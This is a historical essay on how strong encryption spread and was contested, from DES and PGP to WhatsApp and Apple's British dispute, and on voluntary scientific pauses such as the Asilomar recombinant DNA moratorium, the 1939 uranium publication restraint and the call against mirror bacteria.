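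The researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. The EFF's machine made DES very hard to defend, but the government had already opened a public competition for a successor in January 1997. Two Belgians won it with a cipher whose keys have at least 128 bits. The EFF's demonstration may have led people to abandon DES sooner, but it probably didn't make the new standard arrive much earlier.

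IBM had a great deal of influence over how businesses encrypted data for two decades, because its design became part of a government standard and banks, which had no reason to study ciphers, adopted it. The government also limited what IBM could do with that influence. IBM wanted official approval and permission to sell abroad, so it had commercial reasons to accept a shorter key.

### What British intelligence discovered and kept

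Two people who use DES must first share a secret key, which is awkward if they have never met. *Public-key encryption* solves this by giving each person a public key and a private key. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key can unlock it.

James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related way to agree on a key in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997, but Diffie and Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea in 1976, along with essentially Williamson's method. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials.

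Public-key encryption would probably have been invented without any one of the groups that developed it. The mathematics was old, computers were spreading, and people who managed keys had an obvious problem to solve. Even without Diffie and Hellman, the public might have had it soon, because Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had independently begun working on a different public-key scheme in 1974.

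GCHQ had the method about four years before it was published in America, but the public gained nothing from that lead because nobody outside could test the method, improve it or build a product with it. GCHQ seems to have made little use of it at first, since computers were slow and the armed forces already had ways to deliver keys. After the American publications, researchers looked for flaws, a company formed to sell RSA, and the browser maker Netscape built it into the software that protected early online shopping. Public encryption would probably have developed the same way if GCHQ had never made the discovery.

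Secrecy alone doesn't explain this. IBM also kept differential cryptanalysis secret, but it protected millions of people from it by building its knowledge into a cipher that others used, whereas GCHQ had only written internal papers.

### A free program and a government chip

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that used public-key methods to encrypt email and files. A Senate bill had alarmed him by proposing that communications companies ensure the government could read messages when the law allowed it. PGP soon spread abroad over the internet, although American law classed strong encryption as a munition and required a license to export it. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case without charges in January 1996.

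Once copies of PGP had spread, it was too late to recall the program. Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that things without a physical form are much harder to govern than physical ones. PGP fits that well, because officials who could stop a crate at a port had no way to find every copy of a file. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, since the export rules treated printed text more leniently than software.

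PGP made strong encryption available to nearly anyone with a computer, but most email still isn't end-to-end encrypted. Users had to create keys, exchange them and check whose they were. For their 1999 study *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a secret message with a later version of PGP. Most failed, and three accidentally sent the message unencrypted. PGP also worked only if the recipient used it, so the first person in an office to install it gained almost nothing.

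The US government tried to change how encryption was used in April 1993 with the *Clipper chip*, which the NSA had designed for telephones. The chip encrypted calls with an 80-bit key, but each chip also had its own number that could unlock its traffic. Two federal agencies would each hold half of that number, and police with legal authority could get both halves. The scheme was voluntary, and the government hoped to establish it partly by buying devices itself, much as the Navy had done with reactors.

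In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in Clipper. Each transmission began with a 128-bit field from which police could recover the key. The receiving chip checked this field before decrypting anything, but the check was only 16 bits long, so a random string would pass about once in 65,536 tries. At 38 milliseconds per try, finding one took about 42 minutes on average. A user could then send the false field and keep the strong encryption without police being able to read the message.

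The flaw didn't expose anyone's conversations, and exploiting it took a 42-minute search, which was impractical just before a phone call. But it undermined the reason for building the chip, and it made the front page of the *New York Times*. It's uncertain how much the flaw mattered, because Clipper was already in trouble. In a Time/CNN poll that spring, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip once they heard what it did. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held. The Navy had succeeded as an early buyer partly because utilities had no strong objection to its reactor, whereas most private buyers didn't want Clipper's main feature.

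Export limits lasted longer. Netscape had to offer a weaker browser abroad, with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student found one of those keys in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. A 1999 study at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Judges were also ruling against the government, holding that source code was a form of speech. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most strong encryption after a technical review.

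PGP helped show that export limits couldn't keep strong encryption inside the country, but the limits probably ended mainly because of commercial pressure. The software industry wanted the same change as Zimmermann's followers and was far bigger. The limits also left a weakness behind. In 2015, researchers found that over a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the export-grade keys of the 1990s, so attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

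### How the web became encrypted

Since the mid-1990s, websites have been able to encrypt their pages with HTTPS, which stops others on the network from reading or altering them. To use it, a site needs a *certificate*, a file in which an organization that browsers trust confirms that a public key belongs to that site. Certificates usually cost money and took some skill to install, so for twenty years many sites did not use HTTPS.

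Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit set up by the EFF, Mozilla and others, opened to the public in December 2015. It issued free certificates and supplied software that could obtain and renew them automatically. By its count, it was serving nearly 192 million websites in early 2020 with 13 full-time staff and a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, less than two cents per site.

Google, meanwhile, put pressure on sites that didn't encrypt. In 2014 it began ranking encrypted pages slightly higher in search results. From January 2017 its Chrome browser showed a "Not secure" label on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 it did so on every unencrypted page. The label appeared by default, and Chrome had more than half of the browser market, so a site owner who ignored the label risked worrying most visitors.

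According to Mozilla's data, just under 40 percent of Firefox page loads were encrypted with HTTPS when Let's Encrypt opened. The share rose to about 58 percent by June 2017 and 81 percent by February 2020.

Some of that increase would have happened anyway. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance had made large sites more eager to encrypt, and Cloudflare had started giving its customers free certificates in 2014. If the share would otherwise have risen by five points a year, it would have been about 61 percent in early 2020 and reached 81 percent in early 2024. In that case, Let's Encrypt and the browser makers together sped up adoption by about four years. If the earlier trend was steeper, they sped it up by less.

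Dividing the credit between them is harder, because their efforts overlapped. Large sites account for much of people's browsing and could always afford certificates, so search rankings and warnings probably did more than free certificates to get them to encrypt. Small sites had more to gain from a free, automatic certificate. Each effort also helped the other. Chrome could hardly have warned people about every unencrypted site while small sites still had to pay for encryption, and many of those sites might not have bothered with free certificates without browser warnings.

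Google had little to lose from wider use of HTTPS. HTTPS hides browsing from internet providers and people on the same wireless network, but it doesn't stop a site from collecting data about its visitors or showing them Google's advertisements. Google might have been much slower to adopt a default that cut its advertising income.

Governments had less control over HTTPS than over encryption exports. In 2019 Kazakhstan told people to install a state certificate that would have let officials read their encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple changed their browsers to reject it. Kazakhstan had no power over the companies' engineers, and its market was too small to give the companies much reason to comply.

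### Signal's protocol and WhatsApp's billion users

The Signal protocol is a set of rules for encrypting messages end to end. A small group called Open Whisper Systems developed it for its own messaging app. The protocol keeps changing the keys during a conversation, so someone who steals one key can't read every message. The app creates and exchanges the keys itself, so users don't have to do the work that most of PGP's test users had failed at.

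In November 2014 WhatsApp announced that it was adopting Open Whisper Systems' encryption protocol, beginning with text messages on Android phones. By April 2016 it encrypted every message and call between users of its latest version by default. WhatsApp had over a billion users, most of whom had probably never chosen an app for its encryption. Open Whisper Systems' own app, Signal, had far fewer users, so the organization had much more influence through WhatsApp than through Signal.

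WhatsApp probably didn't need Open Whisper Systems' protocol to encrypt messages end to end. Apple's iMessage had done so by default since 2011 using Apple's own design, and WhatsApp's founders already wanted encryption. WhatsApp could have designed a protocol itself, though that would have taken longer and brought a greater risk of mistakes. WhatsApp still had to decide to use encryption, but Open Whisper Systems made that decision easier and the result better.

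Having a free encryption protocol wasn't enough to make Messenger encrypt chats by default, which shows how much WhatsApp's decision to do so mattered. Facebook, which had bought WhatsApp in 2014, offered the same protocol in Messenger in 2016, but only for conversations in which users turned it on. It didn't begin making encryption the default for personal chats until December 2023, more than seven years after WhatsApp. Facebook had to rebuild many of Messenger's features, and in 2019 the American, British and Australian governments publicly asked it not to go ahead without a way for police to read messages.

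Commercial interest also limited what WhatsApp encrypted. The company can still see who contacts whom and when, which is valuable to it and to police. WhatsApp did not offer end-to-end encryption for chats backed up to Google's or Apple's servers until 2021, and then only as an option.

A 2021 Indian rule requires large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a message if a court or authorized official orders it. WhatsApp says it can't do this without breaking its encryption, and its lawyer told the Delhi High Court in 2024 that the service would leave India if forced to break it. The case has been pending since 2021 (Naregal, 2026, *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?*). India is WhatsApp's biggest market, so leaving would hurt the company badly, but it would also anger several hundred million Indian users.

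### Apple's withdrawal in Britain

Apple encrypts everything in iCloud, its online storage service, but by default the company holds the keys to much of that data and can unlock it for police with a warrant. In late 2022, Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an option that keeps the keys to most of this data on the user's own devices.

In January 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a *technical capability notice*, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. According to court papers described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order covered Apple users anywhere in the world and required Apple to remove encryption where that was "reasonably practicable". In February Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection (ADP) to new British users. Apple's support page lists ten kinds of data that these users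 can no longer protect with end-to-end encryption, including photos, notes and device backups.

Another 15 categories, such as passwords and health data, remain end-to-end encrypted, as do iMessage and FaceTime. But users lose more protection than this list shows, because a standard iCloud backup can include a copy of the key to their stored messages.

Apple says that it has never built a back door and never will. Withdrawing Advanced Data Protection let Apple keep that promise but still gave the government much of what it wanted, because Apple can unlock standard backups. The withdrawal didn't satisfy the order, which applied worldwide, and Apple challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. But the British government retreated only after American officials objected, including President Trump, who compared the order to something one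 hears about with China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop the order, as the British campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) noted.

Britain then issued a second notice that covered only British users. The *Financial Times* dated it to September 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new 'backdoor' order over Apple encryption*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case that October because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Apple launches second legal challenge to UK iCloud backdoor order, per report*). Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, had the US government's backing and protected its foreign customers, but it had still not restored ADP in Britain.

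On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even confirming this would endanger national security. The judges haven't yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and they expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Existing British users of ADP will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but as of November 21 they had no deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

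After the ruling, the government spokesperson said that such decisions should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". That is a fair objection to firms deciding how encryption is used, whatever the merits of this notice. But the government made its decision in secret, so voters couldn't judge it until someone leaked the order.

### Are defaults harder to ban?

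Apple could remove Advanced Data Protection in Britain alone because the feature was optional. New British users got the default settings instead, and their phones still worked. This would be much harder for WhatsApp, which encrypts messages by default. Removing encryption only in India would also weaken every conversation between an Indian user and someone abroad, and would break a promise that users everywhere take for granted. A government that wants access to a service encrypted by default therefore has to risk the company leaving or a conflict with a large part of its own population.

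Recent disputes are consistent with this but don't prove it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse material, even in encrypted messages. By mid-2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The European Parliament had made this a condition for discussing detection at all. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the talks were due to end on December 8 but important points remained open. If the talks fail, interim rules that also exclude encrypted messages will apply until April 2028.

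In November 2026 the French government dropped, at least until the end of the parliamentary session, a plan to force WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram to provide access to encrypted chats. Loupia (2026) reports in *Loi "résilience"* that the government hoped this would help pass a security bill stuck for more than a year. In the United States, Congress was expected to vote in December on a defense bill that could include the STOP CSAM Act, a measure against child abuse material. The EFF's Mullin (2026) argues in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that the act would threaten encrypted messaging.

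The popularity of encrypted apps probably made European politicians more cautious, but so did privacy law, civil society campaigns and security experts' warnings. Politicians can change their minds. WhatsApp's default encryption gives governments more reason to avoid a ban, but a government that thinks access matters more can still impose one within its own borders.

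## Can scientists hold a voluntary pause?

In 1974 a small group of molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until someone had worked out how dangerous they were, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did. The group tried to act before the technique had spread too widely for any government to recall, as strong encryption programs did once people had copied them.

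### Foreign genes in a gut bacterium

Bacteria keep some of their genes on plasmids, small rings of DNA that can pass from one bacterium to another. To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts a plasmid open, inserts DNA from another organism and closes the ring. A bacterium that takes up the altered plasmid copies it each time it divides, and soon grows into a colony with millions of copies of the foreign gene.

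In 1972, a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated EcoRI, an enzyme that made this easy. EcoRI cuts DNA at the sequence GAATTC, which turns up by chance about once in every 4,096 (4⁶) letters, so nearly every organism's DNA has many places where the enzyme can cut. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford, found that the cuts leave "sticky" ends, which cling to any other ends EcoRI has made, whatever the species.

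Researchers usually grew the plasmids in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some feared that an altered strain would escape and spread resistance to antibiotics, make a toxin or cause cancer. Their lab practices made an escape more likely. Peterson (2010) writes in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that many had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged pipettes.

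### One laboratory stops and others go on

In 1971 Berg's laboratory planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccine with no visible rise in cancer among the millions who received it, but nobody could rule out harm. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory heard about the plan from Mertz, who was taking a course there, and called Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he postponed the experiment after asking other scientists. When Mertz later made a hybrid of SV40 and a plasmid, she sterilized it instead of putting it into bacteria, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

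Berg's group lost its lead as a result, but its restraint didn't stop other scientists. In 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hall from Berg's, spliced together plasmids with genes for antibiotic resistance and grew them in *E. coli*. By October they had done the same with frog DNA, working with Berg's student John Morrow. Berg heard about it only afterwards and was upset. Other scientists then began asking for plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of them were planning the same kind of tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

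### What the Berg letter asked for

When Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. Berg and six colleagues met in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments.

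They did so that July in a letter with eleven signers, including Cohen and Boyer. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria didn't already have
- joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

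For other animal DNA, such as Morrow's frog genes, they advised only careful thought. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee on the hazards, and called for an international meeting in early 1975. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The pause lasted seven months. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that scientists universally observed it. Grace (2015) interviewed Berg and others for *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for a research institute concerned with risks from AI, and came to the same conclusion. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence is largely what people in the field have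 said. Still, they knew each other well, and decades of interviews and archival work have not revealed a breach.

Some scientists went further than the letter asked. Roy Curtiss in Alabama stopped experiments already under way and sent out hundreds of copies of a 16-page memo calling for tighter limits in some areas. Others resented the letter. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, wished the signers had been less pompous. *Nature* had dropped a word from its version, which made the letter seem to ban research Anderson had been doing for years.

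### Matching precautions to risk

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. The organizers left military uses and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss the technique's effects on society, but didn't.

On the second day, Richard Novick's working group on plasmids proposed detailed restrictions. Anderson asked which members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they had to admit they had little. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without such detailed rules. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked what had changed in six months.

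The meeting might have ended without an agreement if Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, hadn't championed *biological containment*, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that a spill would do little harm. This gave researchers who wanted to resume work a safer way to do it. One group stayed up that night designing a virus for the purpose.

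The organizers then wrote a statement that matched the precautions to the estimated risk. These are the main levels in Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*:

| Risk | Precautions added at this level | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
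| Low | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, cabinets for work that makes a mist | Most DNA from frogs, insects and other cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria | Unsorted DNA from mammals and birds |
| High | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria | Some genes that could make a bacterium more dangerous |
| Too dangerous for now | None thought adequate | DNA from highly dangerous germs, toxin genes |

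Berg had hoped to avoid a formal vote, but the organizers called for a show of hands shortly after noon on the last day. Only four or five people opposed the statement, among them Watson and Cohen, who objected to approving something without seeing its final wording. Fredrickson (1991) adds in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that a new NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Fredrickson was the NIH director who issued the full guidelines in the summer of 1976.

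Those guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and bacteria from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. A liter of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 could still survive if someone spilled it. Weakened bacteria therefore worked best together with good laboratories and small volumes. (The weakened strain later proved hardier than its designers had believed.)

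### Why scientists kept to it

NIH funding is a better explanation for why scientists followed the guidelines than for why they kept to the pause. The NIH paid for most of this research in the United States, and from February 1975 it could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the rules. Grace points out that nobody enforced the pause during the seven months before that, but scientists still kept to it.

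The pause was easier to hold because it was limited. It covered only two kinds of experiment, and the signers had kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. The next steps would be decided at a meeting early the following year, so nobody was giving up a line of work for good.

The signers were also hard to defy. They included some of the leading figures in a small field, where scientists judged each other's grant applications. They published their appeal in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal, so few researchers could say they hadn't heard of it. Scientists get credit for an experiment by publishing how they did it, which would have exposed a breach. Someone could have worked in secret and published after the pause, but would have gained a lead of only a few months. But a company, including an AI company that has promised to pause under certain conditions, can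 profit from a result without publishing it.

Fear of outside intervention did more to produce the agreement at Asilomar than to keep the pause going. On the last evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how courts might treat scientists whose organisms hurt someone, and suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their laboratories. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' session made the scientists more determined to finish what they had begun.

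### The patent and the insulin race

In May 1974, Niels Reimers, a licensing manager at Stanford, read in the *New York Times* that bacteria might one day make insulin. He persuaded a hesitant Cohen to patent the method, and Stanford filed the application that November, during the pause that Cohen and Boyer had both called for by signing the Berg letter.

The pause covered experiments, so filing a patent didn't break it. But it looked bad, and Stanford knew that. Yi found a note, written two weeks before Asilomar, in which Reimers discussed how it would seem to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety, and most participants at Asilomar seem not to have known about it. Morrow and another coauthor, Robert Helling, refused to sign away any claim to be inventors.

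Cohen later defended the patent as a safety measure, since Stanford could require companies that licensed the method to follow the NIH guidelines. That could have been useful, because the guidelines didn't bind private firms. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they originally applied only to work the NIH supported, though other federal agencies later agreed to adopt them. Yi sees little evidence that the patent made anyone more careful.

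In April 1976 Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech, which joined a race to make human insulin in bacteria. The best-documented breach of the guidelines happened during this race, in a university laboratory in San Francisco. Early in 1977 a researcher there cloned rat insulin genes with a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The team learned of the mistake on February 4 and kept working with the clones into March, but eventually destroyed them. A journalist who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory around that time wrote that among the young scientists, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

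Genentech found a way around the strictest rules, which required a P4 laboratory for cloning natural human DNA because a fragment might carry an unknown virus. Boyer's partners instead built the insulin gene from chemicals, so they knew its full sequence, and by September 1978 their bacteria were making human insulin. This was a loophole, but it was also much the kind of change a safety rule should encourage, because it removed the hazard the rule was meant to control.

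Companies generally followed the guidelines even though they didn't have to. Grace reports that they followed them more rigorously than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. A scandal at one firm could have led to a law that applied to all of them.

### Cambridge and Congress

The Asilomar conference didn't reassure the public. Time reported that the conference set off scare headlines, and within two months Senator Edward Kennedy was holding hearings. Critics asked why the people who wanted to do the experiments should write the rules.

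Harvard planned a laboratory for DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something might crawl out of it, "such as a Frankenstein". In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Harvard and MIT complied. The council later voted unanimously to extend the moratorium by three months, as Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*.

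Meanwhile, a panel of seven residents met twice a week for four months. According to Cambridge Day, they included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and none had experience of biological research. They heard both sides, and in December they agreed that the research should go ahead under rules. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the council wrote their advice into law in February 1977. The ordinance required training for all laboratory staff and a safety manual for a city committee to review. Its standards were only slightly stricter than the NIH's, which suggests that ordinary people who took the time could reach conclusions close to the experts'.

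Congress considered at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979 and passed none. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, Kennedy's bill would have set up a commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the failure to divisions among members, some of whom trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Berg later thought that the prospect of commercial products had reduced interest in a ban.

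Harvard lobbied for federal rules that would override local ones like Cambridge's, and withdrew its support for one House bill after an amendment weakened it, according to The Harvard Crimson.

The NIH began to loosen its rules at the end of 1978. By then scientists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous, and had found that bacteria usually can't read natural animal genes properly. In 1981 Congress's technology office judged that early fears of accidentally creating dangerous microbes and letting them escape were largely ill-founded, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Promise and challenge of genetics*. By 2015 the NIH guidelines placed few limits on the research.

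### Foresight, self-protection or overreaction?

The pause probably prevented no disaster, since the danger proved small. Fredrickson argues that a fair judge has to ignore how things turned out, along with the benefits the research later brought. That is the right way to judge the decision to pause. If there had been a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, the expected loss would have been 100 lives, and a precaution that halved the chance would have saved 50 lives on average. Delaying some experiments by seven months would have been reasonable for that benefit. But an assessment of how much the pause changed the technology's safety has to be based on the outcome.

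Scientists still disagree about whether they should have recognized in 1975 that they were overreacting. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence at Asilomar that the laboratory strain rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved so quickly that participants had little time to consider it. Having more infection experts there might have shortened the argument. The guidelines look more like an overreaction than the pause does, because they kept some experiments out of ordinary laboratories for years.

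It is also unclear how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures halve the harm, but if a single escape could destroy civilization, they delay the disaster by about a month. Asilomar's system suited moderate dangers better than extreme ones, although the scientists did postpone some experiments altogether.

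Critics who see Asilomar as a way to avoid outside regulation have good evidence. The organizers chose the participants, narrowed the agenda and edited the final statement after the vote, and many scientists openly wanted to avoid legislation. Scientists also tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's weren't. Pollack admitted to Grace that he would probably have explained away his own worries if they had threatened his work.

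But the desire to avoid regulation doesn't explain the Berg letter well. In July 1974 few politicians had heard of recombinant DNA, and the letter's signers publicly warned that it might be dangerous. Quiet precautions would have drawn less attention. Most likely, fear of an accident led to the pause, and fear of Congress then shaped how the scientists ended it.

Asilomar's most lasting benefit seems to have been better everyday laboratory safety. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church both told Grace that this was among its most important results. Biochemists learned to handle germs properly, which protected them from natural germs as well as engineered ones. When Berg had his laboratory's staff tested in the early 1970s, all of them had antibodies to SV40, so they had been exposed to the virus without noticing.

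Berg's committee deserves only part of the credit. Pollack and others had already raised the alarm, participants at the 1973 conference had asked for a study, and the National Cancer Institute had safety rules for tumor viruses. Some guidelines would probably have appeared within a year or two without the committee. The pause would have been much less likely, since the conference participants had not asked anyone to stop.

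### Physicists and the uranium papers

Time compared the Berg letter to a 1939 appeal in which a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing research on the atom. Chemists in Berlin had discovered a few months earlier that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb.

In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled the Nazis, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest keeping secret any results on the neutrons released when uranium splits. Joliot-Curie's team was measuring those neutrons and published its first result in March. Szilard and his allies persuaded Enrico Fermi and others in America to hold back their own papers, and cabled Paris again. Joliot-Curie answered that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because news of similar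 American work had already reached the press. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, above the true figure of about two and a half. The physicists in America then gave up the pause and published too.

Within days of Joliot-Curie's publication, German physicists wrote to their government about the military and industrial uses of uranium, and officials called a meeting of experts in Berlin before the end of April. They might well have acted soon anyway, since German scientists had discovered fission and could measure neutrons themselves. The publication probably brought the German project forward by months at most.

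A second attempt went better. In 1940, with Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit organized a committee under the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, to which American journals sent papers on fission before printing them. Authors could agree to delay a paper while the journal recorded the date it arrived, so they didn't lose credit for being first. Journals held several papers on plutonium this way until 1946. But the committee started too late to stop the *Physical Review* from publishing the discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium, in June 1940. British scientists protested its publication.

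The best evidence that secrecy misled Germany concerns graphite, which can slow a reactor's neutrons but is useless if it absorbs too many of them. Fermi's group found in 1940 that pure graphite was suitable and kept the result secret at Szilard's urging. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941, probably with impure samples, and concluded that it absorbed too much. The German project relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and bombers later attacked.

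If Fermi had published, the Germans would have had good reason to check Bothe's figure. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed to impurities as the problem, and army officials seem to have thought that heavy water would be cheaper than purer graphite. By 1942 the army had also decided that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war. Secrecy may have kept a useful hint from the Germans, but it probably didn't decide whether they got a bomb.

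A halt in publication can also reveal the secret it is meant to protect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one.

### When a pause can hold

The DNA and uranium cases provide four attempts at restraint, two of which failed to stop others:

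| Attempt | Who had to cooperate | What they gave up | Planned end | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berg's laboratory, 1971 | One laboratory | Putting SV40 genes into bacteria | None | Berg held back, but others planned similar work |
| Szilard's appeal, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Publishing, and credit for being first | None | Collapsed in about two months |
| Breit's committee, 1940 | Mainly American journals and authors | Publishing, but not credit | When secrecy was no longer needed | Largely held, later under military control |
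| Berg letter, 1974 | A small field worldwide | Two kinds of experiment | A meeting in early 1975 | Held for seven months |

A small number of participants isn't enough to sustain a pause. Szilard had to persuade fewer people than Berg did in 1974, but his appeal failed because one good laboratory, Joliot-Curie's, refused, and its rivals then had nothing to gain by waiting. Joliot-Curie would have given up credit for a major discovery with no assurance that others would do the same. Breit's committee largely solved that problem by protecting authors' claims to be first. The Berg letter reduced it by asking everyone to stop at once, for a short time.

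Whether a pause holds also depends on whom the technology endangers. A dangerous bacterium most immediately threatened the people working in the laboratory that made it, so each scientist had a selfish reason to be careful. A uranium bomb threatened whichever side didn't have one, which gave scientists on opposing sides a reason to keep secrets from each other, but not to stop work.

Neither successful pause had to last long without official support. The NIH took over from the Berg letter after seven months, and the army took over the American bomb project in 1942. These cases provide little evidence about whether a purely voluntary pause could last ten years, or continue after companies had built businesses on the work.

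### The call not to make mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked that nobody try to make one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

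Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go largely unnoticed in people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. It would have trouble digesting much natural food but could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and some kinds could also make their own food from light and carbon dioxide. The scientists feared it could spread through whole ecosystems. They thought making one was at least ten years away and asked funders not to support it. They didn't want to stop research on mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

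Some of the signers were giving up their own plans. Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, had been working toward a mirror cell. As with Berg in 1971, the warning was more credible because it came from people who had wanted to do the work. But Berg's group acted when other laboratories could do the experiment within months, whereas nobody in 2024 could make a mirror bacterium. Stopping early is easier because no company depends on the product and no scientist is about to be the first to make it.

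Scientists discussed the call at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 and at later conferences in Paris and Manchester. They have found it harder to agree on where research should stop short of a living cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would be useful for making mirror drugs, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to make. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist whose laboratory has made mirror enzymes, has argued against halting research on mirror molecules. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that the international community still had no plan for the risk.

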